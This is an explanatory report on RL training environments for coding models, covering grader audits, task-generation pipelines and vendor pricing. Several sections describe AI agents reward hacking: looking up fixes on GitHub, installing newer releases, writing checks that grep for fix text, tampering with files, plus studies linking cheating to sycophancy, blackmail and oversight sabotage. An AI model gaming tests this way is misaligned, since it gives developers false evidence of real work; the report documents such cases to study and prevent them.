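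A model blocked from one way of cheating may find another. Poolside, which develops coding models, describes in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* agents that went to GitHub for reference solutions after the company had removed them from the local copy. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, describes the same problem in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on its models of that name. One agent installed a newer release of the program it was meant to repair and looked there for the fix.

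### Checking a single task

The two easiest checks come first. The reference solution must pass, and an agent that does nothing must fail. If both pass, the grader is rewarding an agent for doing nothing. Task authors make similar checks when they write the tests, but A.Team's *How to staff the engineering under an RL roadmap* recommends repeating them after every change to a task. Repeating them also catches tasks that have stopped working because an outside component changed. A.Team supplies engineers to labs and benefits if labs think this work needs senior staff, but these checks require little labour.

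Checking that a task's reference solution passes and its original code fails catches only some faults. SWE-Gym had already confirmed both for each task, and most of the tasks in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' audit still had a test that rejected correct fixes.

The next step is to read transcripts of real attempts and compare them with their scores. OpenAI did this on a large scale for SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter examined the prompts, tests and attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the automated analysis, and found 249. The engineers were more likely to report tests that checked too little, which suggests that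 AI reviewers may miss some false passes.

After that, someone should try to earn the reward without doing the work. A.Team suggests that a senior engineer spend an hour on this for each new grader. AI models can also try. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write wrong solutions that would still pass for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 58%, so a newer model may be able to cheat on a task that an older one could not.

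These attackers could see the tests and part of the reference solution, which a model in training normally can't. Rajan also counted any difference in behaviour from the reference solution, but Sonnet 5.5's solutions differed on a case described in the prompt in only 22% of tasks. The comparison with the reference solution was essential, because when Sonnet 5.5 wasn't shown any of that solution, 31% of its supposed exploits turned out to be the correct fix.

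Repairing a task can introduce new errors. When an AI model wrote tests to block these wrong solutions, 62% of the tests also rejected the reference solution. The task's author therefore has to go back to the first check after any repair.

Finally, the lab has to watch the reward during training, since the model may find a way to cheat that the testers missed. A rising reward doesn't prove that the model is getting better at the task. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with judges that had known biases, such as a preference for answers that praised themselves. Once a model learned to exploit the bias, its reward from the biased judge kept rising while its reward from an unbiased judge levelled off or fell. Labs can look for the same divergence by having a more careful grader, or a person, score a sample of rollouts.

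### How MiMo-V2.6 audits its rewards

*MiMo-V2.6* gives an unusually full account of these checks in a large training run. Before training, a coding agent attempts each coding task four times. An auditing agent receives the four attempts, their transcripts and test results, the prompt, the tests and the reference solution. It works out what a correct solution requires, judges each attempt and compares its judgement with the reward. Disagreements go to further review. Xiaomi also runs the tests eight times to check that the result doesn't vary.

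To prevent cheating, Xiaomi removes later commits, leftover build files and other traces of the solution, and restricts internet access. A "hack agent" then searches for anything the cleaning missed. It found many ways to cheat that Xiaomi hadn't seen in training. The team repeated the cleaning and searching until the agent could no longer cheat in any environment.

Auditing continues during training. For most coding tasks, another AI grader examines each group of rollouts together. If it confirms that a rollout relied on a leaked answer, it changes that rollout's reward to zero and recalculates the group's advantages. Xiaomi's version of GRPO subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so if two of eight rollouts succeeded, each success would start with an advantage of +0.75. If the grader then found that one of them had used a leaked answer, that rollout's advantage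 would fall to −0.125 and the honest success's would rise to +0.875.

The grader also ranks the successful attempts by quality and gives the better ones a larger share of the positive advantage. For some tasks with high pass rates, Xiaomi instead multiplies the test result by scores for the solution and for how the model worked. Passing attempts can then earn different rewards, so the task is useful for training even when every attempt passes.

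Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the final run. That figure excludes any cheating the grader missed, and it doesn't by itself show how much cheating the defences prevented. Xiaomi compared two smaller runs, one with the group grader and one without. Without it, attempts quickly grew longer, gains in the pass rate were hard to sustain, and separate audits found more workarounds, such as code that hid errors. Because the grader both penalises cheating and rewards quality, the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the difference. Grading took 12.7% of the larger model's $2.6 million reinforcement-learning budget, or about $330,000.

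### Defects in widely used collections

Recent audits have found many defects in public collections, but they count different things:

| Collection | What the auditors counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Tasks with a test that rejects a correct fix | 55% of 2,001 | Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
| SWE-Gym, audited tasks | Passing solutions that break something else | 26% of 1,854 | Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
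| SWE-bench Pro | Tasks with a serious flaw of any kind | about 30% of 731 | OpenAI |
| SWE-smith | Passing solutions in training data that were wrong | 6.9% of 873 | Rajan |
| R2E-Gym | Passing solutions in training data that were wrong | 5.4% of 485 | Rajan |

The last two figures are lower partly because Rajan used a narrower definition. A solution counted as wrong only if it differed from the reference on a case the prompt described and an AI reviewer then judged it wrong. In SWE-smith, 19.4% met the first condition. No person checked the reviewers' verdicts, and a second AI reviewer would have put the share of wrong solutions higher.

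Repairing a collection of tasks takes a lot of work and may still leave some open to cheating. Rajan notes that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on its second version, repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan's attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from that version. The labs' private tasks could be better or worse than these public ones.

### What flawed graders do to training

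Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested whether auditing tasks leads to better models. They trained the same small model on 512 original SWE-Gym tasks and on 512 audited ones of similar difficulty, with three runs for each set. Training on the audited tasks produced scores 2.4 points higher on held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Training on the original tasks did not improve the SWE-bench Pro score. The gains are modest, and scores from individual runs overlapped between the two sets on each benchmark, but the sets shared 314 tasks, so only 198 of the 512 differed.

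Replacing the tasks that the model never solved took fewer resources but didn't produce the same gain. Under the GRPO rule, flawed tasks that the model never solves rarely affect it, because every attempt gets the same reward. Flawed tasks that it sometimes solves are more harmful, because their mixed rewards change its behaviour. These tasks supplied about a fifth of the groups with mixed rewards, with or without the filter. A pass rate can therefore show that the model can learn from a task, but not whether the task teaches the right behaviour.

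The effect of false passes is harder to predict. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with graders built to make errors. When the grader rejected some correct answers, the models mostly just learned more slowly. When it accepted any answer containing a particular word, the outcome depended on the word. The model trained with "Certainly" added the word to working that was mostly sound, and its accuracy levelled off too low. The model trained with "python" began writing imitation code with invented results, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. The grader's error rate at the start didn't predict which would happen, so a low error rate on a sample of attempts is limited reassurance.

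The evidence is less clear for more realistic coding tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of the false passes, but detected no change in benchmark scores. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong solutions, so they could have missed an improvement.

### Whether cheating carries over

A model that learns to cheat on one task may also cheat on others. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded cheating. They then gave it new coding problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of problems, but only slightly on two others. Teaching the model beforehand never to game an evaluation didn't stop it from learning to cheat on coding tasks.

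Models can also learn to cheat by imitation. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a number puzzle that they could either solve or pass by tampering with the files. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on a stronger model's successful attempts, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. In later reinforcement learning, two of them cheated in 80–90% of attempts at their peak, although some still did not learn to cheat. The cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems. The fine-tuning data included the cheating examples because they had passed the tests, and passing tests is a common criterion for selecting such data.

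Some studies find that learning to cheat affects a model's behavior well beyond code. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to cheat at coding raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested models in invented scenarios that offered chances to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models that had learned to cheat in training behaved worse in these tests, but models that had the same training without learning to cheat did not.

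OpenAI's results were more mixed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of o3-mini cheated about 80% of the time by the end of training. Its scores for deception and for sabotaging oversight rose, but it still scored 0% on the study's main test of misalignment. The evidence is therefore stronger that cheating spreads to similar coding tasks than that it changes a model's general character, and most of this evidence comes from experiments designed to make models cheat.

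Jose and Stastny also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misalignment. The model still learned to cheat, so a lab using this method would also have to fix the task.

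## Having AI produce the tasks

Experts needed nearly five hours to write each task in *SpreadsheetBench 2*. The Chinese company Alibaba used AI agents to build 800,000 coding tasks, and nobody worked on them one by one. At the *SpreadsheetBench 2* rate, writing that many tasks would take about 4 million hours, or some 2,000 people working full-time for a year.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi have published the most complete accounts of generated tasks, meaning tasks produced mainly by an AI pipeline. All three use agents to find material, build the environment, write the tests and check the result. The companies have reason to present their own products well, although Alibaba and DeepSeek both admit faults in their pipelines.

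### Qwen3-Coder-Next: code changes from GitHub

In March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, which covers a relatively small coding model. The report outlines two ways of making tasks, and *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the first in detail.

The team started with about 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and discarded those that were very large or had no tests. It preferred ones linked to a report of the problem, because the report can serve as the prompt. About 1 million, or 3%, remained.

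For each of these, a language model separated the tests from the fix. A building agent then got the project running in a container and wrote a test script that had to fail on the broken version of the project and pass on the repaired one. The agent could switch between the two versions, and if the script didn't meet both conditions, the agent saw the result and tried again. On a sample set aside for testing, these retries raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%.

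Agents cheat when building tasks as well as when solving them. Some wrote scripts that searched the source code for the text of the fix, which distinguishes code with the fix from code without it, but doesn't run the program. The pipeline therefore had a language model inspect each script and reject any that did this, while the agent could still write a proper one. In a trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a script that distinguished the two versions for 85% of them, but did so without cheating for only 77.8%. A cheaper model that Alibaba trained for the job managed 78.4%, with much better results in Python (85%) than in C and C++ (57.5%).

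In the full run, Alibaba's builder succeeded on 75.9% of the candidates and produced 717,122 tasks. Another 90,571 tasks came from pull requests with no linked report and used the pull requests' titles and descriptions as prompts. The total was 807,693 tasks from nearly 53,000 projects.

The second method adds bugs to working code from public collections that already have running environments and tests. A model or a fixed rule damages the code, and the pipeline keeps the bug only if it makes an existing test fail and undoing it makes the test pass again. A model writes a matching bug report. The technical report attributes about 800,000 tasks to this method. That is so close to the total in *SWE-Universe* that the two figures may refer to the same tasks, so adding them could count those tasks twice.

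A checking agent then looks for ambiguous prompts, unsuitable environments and tests that don't match the prompt. It was right on 78.7% of the examples that people had labelled. If it were equally accurate on all 807,693 tasks, it would misjudge about 172,000.

Alibaba's team had a larger Qwen model attempt the tasks from pull requests, then trained a smaller model to imitate 500,000 of the successful attempts. For reinforcement learning, the team removed tasks that were too easy and those whose failures seemed to be noise.

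### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: sessions from people's work

DeepSeek makes more use of people's sessions with its models. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its September technical report on the model of that name, the company encourages employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their routine work. Those who are willing send back their sessions with comments.

For general office work, the pipeline builds imitations of the tools that appear in these sessions, from common business applications to specialised company systems. The imitations accept the same inputs as the originals, return results in the same format and enforce the same restrictions. Employees also report failures, and the pipeline recreates the circumstances of those failures so the model can practise. For example, if a model had refunded a customer twice because the first confirmation arrived late, the pipeline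 could build an order system with the same delay.

Coding tasks come from two places. One is work sessions that were very complex or in which the model did badly, and the other is popular public repositories. Several agents then work on each task:

1. A planning agent checks that the project can run in a container and that a program could verify the work. It chooses a point in the session or the project's history as the start, and decides what to test.
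2. A second agent installs what the project needs, writes the prompt and the tests, tries them out and removes any traces of the solution.
3. Several different agents attempt the task.
4. An inspection agent examines the task and the attempts for factual errors, tests that don't match the prompt and ways to cheat.
5. If the inspection agent finds a problem, a repair agent fixes it and adjusts any tests that are too easy or too hard. The task then goes through the checks again.

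DeepSeek also trains its model to write better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness. If difficulty were the only reward, the model could earn it most easily by writing impossible tasks. The pipeline rechecks old tasks whenever a new training run uses them, because a stronger model's attempts may expose faults that earlier attempts did not.

DeepSeek says the model's ability to construct tasks "remains far from perfect". The description of the pipeline doesn't give the number of tasks or the share that fail inspection, so outsiders can't tell how often the agents get a task right the first time.

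### MiMo-V2.6: rebuilding existing software

Xiaomi used five methods to create coding tasks for *MiMo-V2.6*, released in October 2026. Agents turned pull requests into tasks, wrote tests for requests that employees had made in their daily work, and created programming jobs with long, detailed specifications. The other two methods were rebuilding parts of existing software and extending tasks into longer jobs.

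*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to create these rebuilding tasks from a program's source code alone, with no pull request, bug report or existing tests. In the earlier invoice example, the method would delete the code that reads dates and ask the model to write it again.

An agent first looks for a feature that can be observed from outside, such as a command or a library function, and traces the code behind it. It removes the core of that code and keeps the removed part as the reference solution. The prompt describes the inputs and the visible behaviour but leaves the method open. To write the tests, an agent runs the original program on a range of inputs and records the results. It then reviews each test and loosens any that check for details the prompt doesn't specify, such as the exact wording of an error message.

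The pipeline first runs each task's tests in six fresh containers. The tests must fail in the two that hold the unfinished project and pass in the four that hold the original code. One agent then searches for leftover copies of the answer, and another reviews four attempts to see whether the test results were correct. Finally, a frontier model attempts each task several times, and the pipeline keeps only tasks that the model solved in some attempts but not all. This produced 5,545 training tasks from 3,185 projects in 23 programming languages. The median reference solution adds or deletes 142 lines.

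This collection is tiny compared with Alibaba's, but the checks seem to be worth the loss of tasks. Ye and colleagues trained an earlier MiMo model on several versions of the collection. Training on a random 3,000 of the checked tasks produced better scores on all three tests than training on about 8,000 unchecked ones. Training on the full checked set produced a score 4.6 percentage points higher than training on the unchecked set on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding jobs, but only 0.6 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. The unchecked tasks hadn't gone through any of the cleaning or filtering stages, so we can't tell from this comparison which stages mattered.

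Agents make longer tasks by repeatedly adding requirements, making parts of the work depend on one another and writing tests for the combined result. An agent could extend the invoice task by asking for a separate date setting for each supplier, then for a command that uses those settings to correct invoices already on file.

### What the raw material supplies and what it misses

Past code changes are the richest source of coding tasks because each one can supply a real problem, a working fix and tests. Most of them are unusable, however. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes another pipeline, which reduced 6 million pull requests to 100,000 verified tasks, or fewer than 2%. The fixes are also public, so a model may be able to look them up, and the earlier audits found that the tests are often too narrow. Old changes also come with old software, a problem *Change2Task* (2026)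 tries to solve by recreating the original problem in a recent version of the same project.

Using existing code greatly widens the choice of tasks, since any working feature can become one. However, the method assumes that whatever the program does is correct. If the invoice program already misread 04/03/2026 as 3 April, an agent studying it could conclude that suppliers write the month first, and both the prompt and the tests would repeat the mistake. Rebuilding a feature also doesn't involve deciding whether anyone needs it.

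Product use shows what people want from a model and where it fails them, which is hard to learn from public code. But it doesn't supply a grader. An employee's request arrives without tests, so Xiaomi's agents have to write them and may misunderstand what the employee meant. People also tend not to ask for things they assume the model can't do. The staff and partners of an AI company probably do more programming than most office workers, and little nursing or construction work. DeepSeek's contributors take part voluntarily, whereas a later section covers a different way of gathering material, Meta's recording of staff computers.

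*ASTRA* (2026), from the Chinese property company Beike, describes a pipeline that turns documents into tasks without human help. An AI reads a text and writes a question that takes several steps to answer, along with the answer to each step. It then writes code that lets the model carry out the steps with tools, so that a program can check each result. To compare two hospitals' patients per doctor, a model might look up four numbers. The pipeline rejects questions that call for a recommendation or a ranking before the last step, because no tool can produce one. Much professional work consists of making judgments like these partway through, such as deciding which of two conflicting reports to believe before continuing.

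Invented scenarios can cover any kind of workplace and don't expose anyone's private files. For *MiMo-V2.6*, a planning agent designs a workspace and looks up real information on the web to make it plausible. Other agents create the documents and databases, and a reviewer checks that names, dates and figures agree across them. An agent then explores the workspace and writes tasks with rubrics. Stronger and weaker models attempt the tasks, and a reviewer corrects criteria that reject good work or accept incomplete work. Xiaomi has made thousands of environments this way.

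A consistent set of files may still be unrealistic, because two departments in a real company often have different figures for the same thing. Li and colleagues surveyed the field and found well-established methods for checking whether an environment works correctly, but little research on measuring how varied, complex or realistic it is. In its technical report, Alibaba warns of a related problem earlier in training, where heavy use of synthetic data can make a model too specialised and its answers less varied.

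### Whether generated tasks are enough

Vendors that sell experts' time say that people remain essential. Foody calls humans "really central" to building environments, with models helping, and says that Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter. Invisible Technologies, another vendor, argues that building an environment takes expert input at every stage. These vendors are promoting their own services, but there is a reasonable worry that an AI may only be able to write tasks that test for what it already knows. A model trained on those tasks could then catch up with that AI but never overtake it.

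The essay *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* argues that people can't write thousands more tasks for every domain. That may well be true, and it would make generated tasks useful, but whether they are good enough depends on how the pipelines make them.

The worry about a ceiling is weakest where the pipeline works backwards from a known answer. It is much easier to delete a function than to write one, and much easier to add a bug than to find it, so a weak model can set a task that a stronger model can't solve. The expertise is in the original code, which programmers wrote for their own reasons, often years earlier. The vendors are right that the knowledge came from people, but a lab didn't have to hire those people to write tasks.

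Filtering sets a different limit on how hard the tasks can be. Ye and colleagues drop every task that the frontier model fails on all its attempts, because they can't tell whether it is hard or broken. Some of the discarded tasks are presumably sound but too hard for any current model. The limit rises as models improve, because a lab can retry the discarded tasks with a better model. A model can also learn to succeed regularly on a task that the frontier model solved only once. But to confirm that a task beyond every current model is sound, a lab would still need a person to solve it blind.

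Some generated tasks have no known answer to work back from. For short programming problems, Alibaba had its models write several candidate tests and solutions, then kept the tests that agreed with most of the solutions. The models' own ability limits this method. If most of the solutions contain the same mistake, the vote will favour tests that reward it, and a model that gets the problem right will fail.

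Supporters of generated tasks also argue that checking is easier than solving. Chen and colleagues rely on this when they run each test script on the broken and repaired code instead of verifying the whole build. The check takes few resources and works for hundreds of thousands of tasks. The SWE-Gym audit showed that it can't establish that the prompt asks for everything the tests require. That takes judgement, and Alibaba's checking agent was wrong about one time in five on such questions.

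Models should become better checkers as they improve, but they aren't good enough yet. In the podcast *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman lists several weaknesses that could continue to limit models, including that they can't check themselves well enough.

A third argument is that models can practise whatever they are bad at. DeepSeek's replays do this with failures from real work, and *EnvHarness* (2026) proposes reshaping existing environments around a model's weaknesses. But people found many of the failures DeepSeek used. An employee will report a broken spreadsheet but may miss a subtle mistake in a chemistry calculation, so this method probably works least well where expertise is scarce. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge,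 though the cause could be either its training tasks or its smaller size.

Such gaps matter less if skills carry over from one field to another. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra, told Patel that reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent in practice. He therefore thought it unlikely, though possible, that models would end up extremely good only at what people put into environments or benchmarks. If he is right, generated coding tasks could make up for some of the expert tasks labs lack.

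For coding, the pipelines largely refute the claim that experts must be involved at every stage. The vendors' case is stronger for work that leaves no record a program can check, such as negotiating a contract or deciding on a treatment. Foody's 2.5 million hours show that customers still pay for a lot of expert time, but AI might have been able to do some of that work.

### What people still do

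People still supply much of the material. They write the code, make the requests and report the failures that DeepSeek and Xiaomi turn into tasks. Xiaomi's security tasks depend on OSS-Fuzz, a project that looks for flaws in open-source software by feeding it unexpected input, and that provides tens of thousands of bugs people have confirmed by hand. Xiaomi's pipeline uses each bug's crash report to produce both the prompt and the grader, which accepts an input only if it causes the same type of error in the same place. The grader needs no human or AI judge, because a person has already made the difficult judgement that the bug is real.

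People also have to check that the automated checks work. Alibaba needed a set of tasks labelled by people to measure how often its checking agent is right, which was 78.7% of the time. After the model learned to reconnect projects to GitHub and download the fixes, Alibaba's staff blocked the commands it used, then read through attempts by hand to confirm that the cheating had stopped.

Reading a generated task is often not enough to judge it. For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), researchers had agents draft coding tasks and then wrote reference solutions as part of their review. This exposed tasks that read well but were far too simple or too complex. If a task still failed their checks after two rounds of revision, they rewrote it by hand or dropped it, and they ended up with 33 tasks. A lab could not review 800,000 tasks this way, but it could review a random sample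 and estimate from it how many of the rest are faulty.

Someone also has to decide what the model should practise. Coding made up 68% of the tasks in Xiaomi's main training run, visual design 13%, and general tool use 12%, with security and following long contexts making up the rest. Coding's share is probably so large partly because coding tasks are the easiest to generate and check. Even for coding, Xiaomi supplemented the tasks from its own five routes with public tasks and tasks licensed from vendors.

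## Buying tasks: prices, suppliers and contractors

A lab that can generate hundreds of thousands of coding tasks still has reason to buy other kinds. Generation works best where existing code supplies the answer, and most office work has no equivalent. Vendors sell copies of business software and tasks written by lawyers or accountants, and they supply contractors who can write more. Labs don't publish what they pay, so nearly all known prices come from people in the industry, many of whom are sellers.

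### What labs pay

In January 2026, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually cost $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software tasks could reach $20,000, but rarely did. Contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and a researcher at a newer lab had seen some for $300,000 to $500,000. At $1,000 a task, a contract of that size would buy 300 to 500 tasks.

Copies of software cost extra. Kourabi and Patel put a copy of a simple website at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. If a copy supports 300 tasks, the cheaper one adds about $67 per task and the more expensive one adds $1,000. Labs reuse these copies for later models, which spreads the cost further.

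The price also depends on who else can buy. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A vendor would charge about that much if it otherwise expected to sell the same tasks to four or five labs. A $2,000 task may therefore be no better than a $500 one, because the buyer may have paid the difference to keep it from competitors.

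Later sources quote higher top prices. Some months later, Foody, Mercor's chief executive, gave $2,000 as a typical price for a task in a legal environment and $50 to $10,000 as the full range. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis analysts said on a podcast that labs would pay more than $10,000 for a top coding task, according to 许's Chinese account of the conversation, *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*. A price that was rare in January may have become fairly ordinary for the hardest software work, but none of these sources gives the number of tasks sold at that level.

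Foody described two ways Mercor can set a price. It can start from what an improvement is worth to the customer and work back to the number of tasks needed, or it can start from its costs and add a margin that depends on how unusual the task is. If a task takes ten hours and the expert earns $150 an hour, labour costs $1,500, and at a price of $2,000 the margin would be 25% of the price.

The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports Mercor's claim that it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, which comes to about $1.5 billion a year. The host of Foody's talk put Mercor's revenue at an annual rate of about $2 billion. On these figures, contractors would receive roughly 73% of revenue, close to the 75% in Foody's example.

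His claim that certain frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month is harder to reconcile with the other figures. At $2,000 each, one such lab would spend $1.2 billion a year, and two would together spend more than Mercor's revenue. Either many of those tasks cost far less than $2,000 or few labs buy at that rate for long.

### The billion-dollar report

The best-known figure for spending on environments comes from the technology news site The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. No published account confirms that Anthropic spent that much.

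*RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing, gives a much lower estimate of actual spending. It says Anthropic is the largest single buyer but spends only tens of millions of dollars a year, which is likely to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even a fivefold increase from $90 million would reach only $450 million. However, Wing's figure covers vendors focused on coding and computer use, so it may leave out much of what Anthropic pays firms like Mercor for experts' time.

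Compute costs far more on either estimate. *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute. Epoch AI relied on The Information's reporting of Anthropic's own projections for the year. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. A billion dollars would be about 15% of the 2025 compute bill, but about 2.5% of a year's spending at the third-quarter 2026 rate.

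Those compute totals include the cost of serving customers, so measuring task spending against them understates its share of research spending. Barber and Denain made a narrower comparison with OpenAI's compute budget for research and development, which was projected at about $19 billion for 2026. A billion dollars is about 5% of that. OpenAI is a larger company, but the comparison shows that a lab could double its spending on tasks and barely change its total costs.

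Estimates for the whole industry are much larger and less certain. The SemiAnalysis analysts said that frontier labs' budgets for reinforcement-learning data would total well over $10 billion in 2026. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the training-data trade, relays a similar figure from investors and insiders, but it counts training data of every kind and calls the estimates rough. Sales by the largest known vendors, Mercor's $2 billion and the roughly $1 billion a year that Kourabi and Patel attributed to its competitor Surge, would together make up less than a third of the SemiAnalysis total. Either dozens of smaller vendors and the labs' own teams account for the rest, or the total is too high.

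Chinese labs buy from some of the same firms. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. That estimate also covers more than environments, and nobody has published a separate figure for environments alone.

### Whether cheap tasks waste compute

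If compute costs so much more than tasks, a lab might do well to pay extra for better tasks. Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize argued this in an August 2025 post and tried to estimate how much extra. Mechanize sold carefully made tasks, and the post ended with an advertisement for engineers to make them.

Models process text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. Erdil and colleagues assumed that a rollout on a demanding task used 100,000 tokens, and they valued a million tokens at $15, the price xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model. A rollout therefore cost $1.50. With 64 rollouts per task, one training run spent $96 on the task, and they assumed that a lab would use each task five times:

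> $1.50 × 64 × 5 = $480

They therefore claimed that paying much less than about $500 for a task was inefficient. They also expected rollouts to grow fivefold within a year, to 500,000 tokens, which gives the lifetime figure of $2,400 mentioned earlier and a correspondingly higher price for a task.

The post bases task price on compute cost, using a rule that the two should rise in proportion. It supports the rule with an analogy, cheap tires on a Ferrari, but doesn't derive it. Comparing total costs is more informative. With $480 of compute, a $100 task costs the lab $580 in total and a $500 task costs $980, so the $500 task is worth buying if the model learns at least 69% more from it. With $2,400 of compute, the totals are $2,500 and $2,900, and the model needs to learn only 16% more. Expensive compute does make good tasks a better buy, as the post argues, but the sensible price depends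 on how much paying more improves the task, and the post has no data on that.

The compute cost itself is also very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Tokens per rollout | Rollouts | Price per million tokens | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 64 | $15 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 | 64 | $15 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 | 16 | $15 | $24 | $120 |
| 100,000 | 64 | $2.25 | $14.40 | $72 |
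| 500,000 | 16 | $2.25 | $18 | $90 |
| 2,500,000 | 64 | $15 | $2,400 | $12,000 |

The rows with 16 rollouts matter because Erdil and colleagues attribute the figure of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, whereas DeepSeek's own report gives 16 answers per question. The $2.25 price is the full price minus a profit margin of 85%, the least that SemiAnalysis analysts thought Anthropic earned on API sales. Erdil and colleagues use the full price because a lab that uses its chips for training can't sell the output they would otherwise produce. That is reasonable if customers would buy everything the lab could produce, but otherwise the true cost is closer to $2.25. The last row extends the fivefold annual growth in rollout length for a second year, and it is the only row in which the rule supports a price of $10,000.

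Foody said that Mercor spent about $500,000 on compute to train GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, on 1,800 tasks, or about $278 a task. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the compute. Mechanize's rule would justify that price only if the lab used the tasks about seven times. But Foody didn't say what the tasks cost to make, and a frontier lab's model would probably cost more to run.

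The most serious objection is that cheap tasks can still be good. An automated pipeline can generate many candidates, test them and discard most before a lab uses much compute on any of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that each candidate costs $5 to generate, $12 to attempt eight times and $20 to audit, and that one in five survives. Each usable task then costs $185, well below Mechanize's floor, and the lab runs its full set of rollouts only on the survivors. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated pipeline that reduced 450,000 pull requests to 21,336 tasks in a similar way, and they expect labs to use similar pipelines.

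Auditing misses some faults, as the SWE-Gym results showed, and the approach needs a known answer to check against. Erdil and colleagues' argument is stronger for tasks such as a contract dispute or a set of accounts, where someone has to supply the answer. They predicted that labs would move from generated tasks and cheap contractors to full-time experts who spend months on a subject. More than a year later, generated tasks are more common than ever in coding, but prices for the hardest hand-made tasks have risen about as much as they expected.

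### Who sells tasks

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 new companies selling environments by January 2026. Almost all were at the earliest stage of outside investment, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some hire overseas developers to copy the appearance of shopping and delivery sites. Others, like Mechanize, focus on software engineering. Losing one customer could ruin a company of this size, so a lab that depends on such a supplier has to consider whether the supplier will still exist next year to repair its tasks.

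Anthropic has dealt with this by buying from many vendors. Kourabi and Patel believe it worked with more than a dozen environment companies, and say it was often a new vendor's first customer. They say Anthropic does this so that competition will push prices down, while the vendors' investors pay part of the cost. Managing so many vendors takes effort, and Anthropic reportedly requires most of them to package their work for the same technical framework. OpenAI is thought to spend more in total but use fewer vendors.

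Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing began by supplying people to label data or judge answers, and now sell tasks and environments too. A founder described their advantage to Barber and Denain as "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a large project faster than a lab could hire for it. The customer also pays for the companies' supervisors and quality checks.

Mercor's customers most often order tasks of a particular kind at a price per task. Mercor also sells ready-made datasets from a catalogue, which newer labs tend to choose. Foody says the company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these datasets, and he thinks it makes no sense for ten labs each to build their own version of the same data. Customers can also hire the experts by the hour and manage them directly, though Foody says this has become a small part of the business.

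In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a New York company that had copied hundreds of business applications in two years. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor was already a customer and that Deeptune also supplied frontier labs directly. Mercor's experts write tasks and graders, and Deeptune builds the software in which models attempt the tasks. Foody had personally invested in Deeptune's $43 million funding round less than four months earlier, and said the prospect of buying the company was in many ways his main motive. The companies didn't disclose the purchase price.

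Foody justified the purchase by saying that environments had become the constraint on training. At the time, Mercor was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion, double its value the previous October, so he had a financial incentive to describe his new product as scarce. But the purchase does make practical sense, because an accountant writing a task needs to know what the copied software can do, and a missing function is easier to fix when the developers work for the same company. Other vendors that relied on Deeptune would now have to buy from a competitor.

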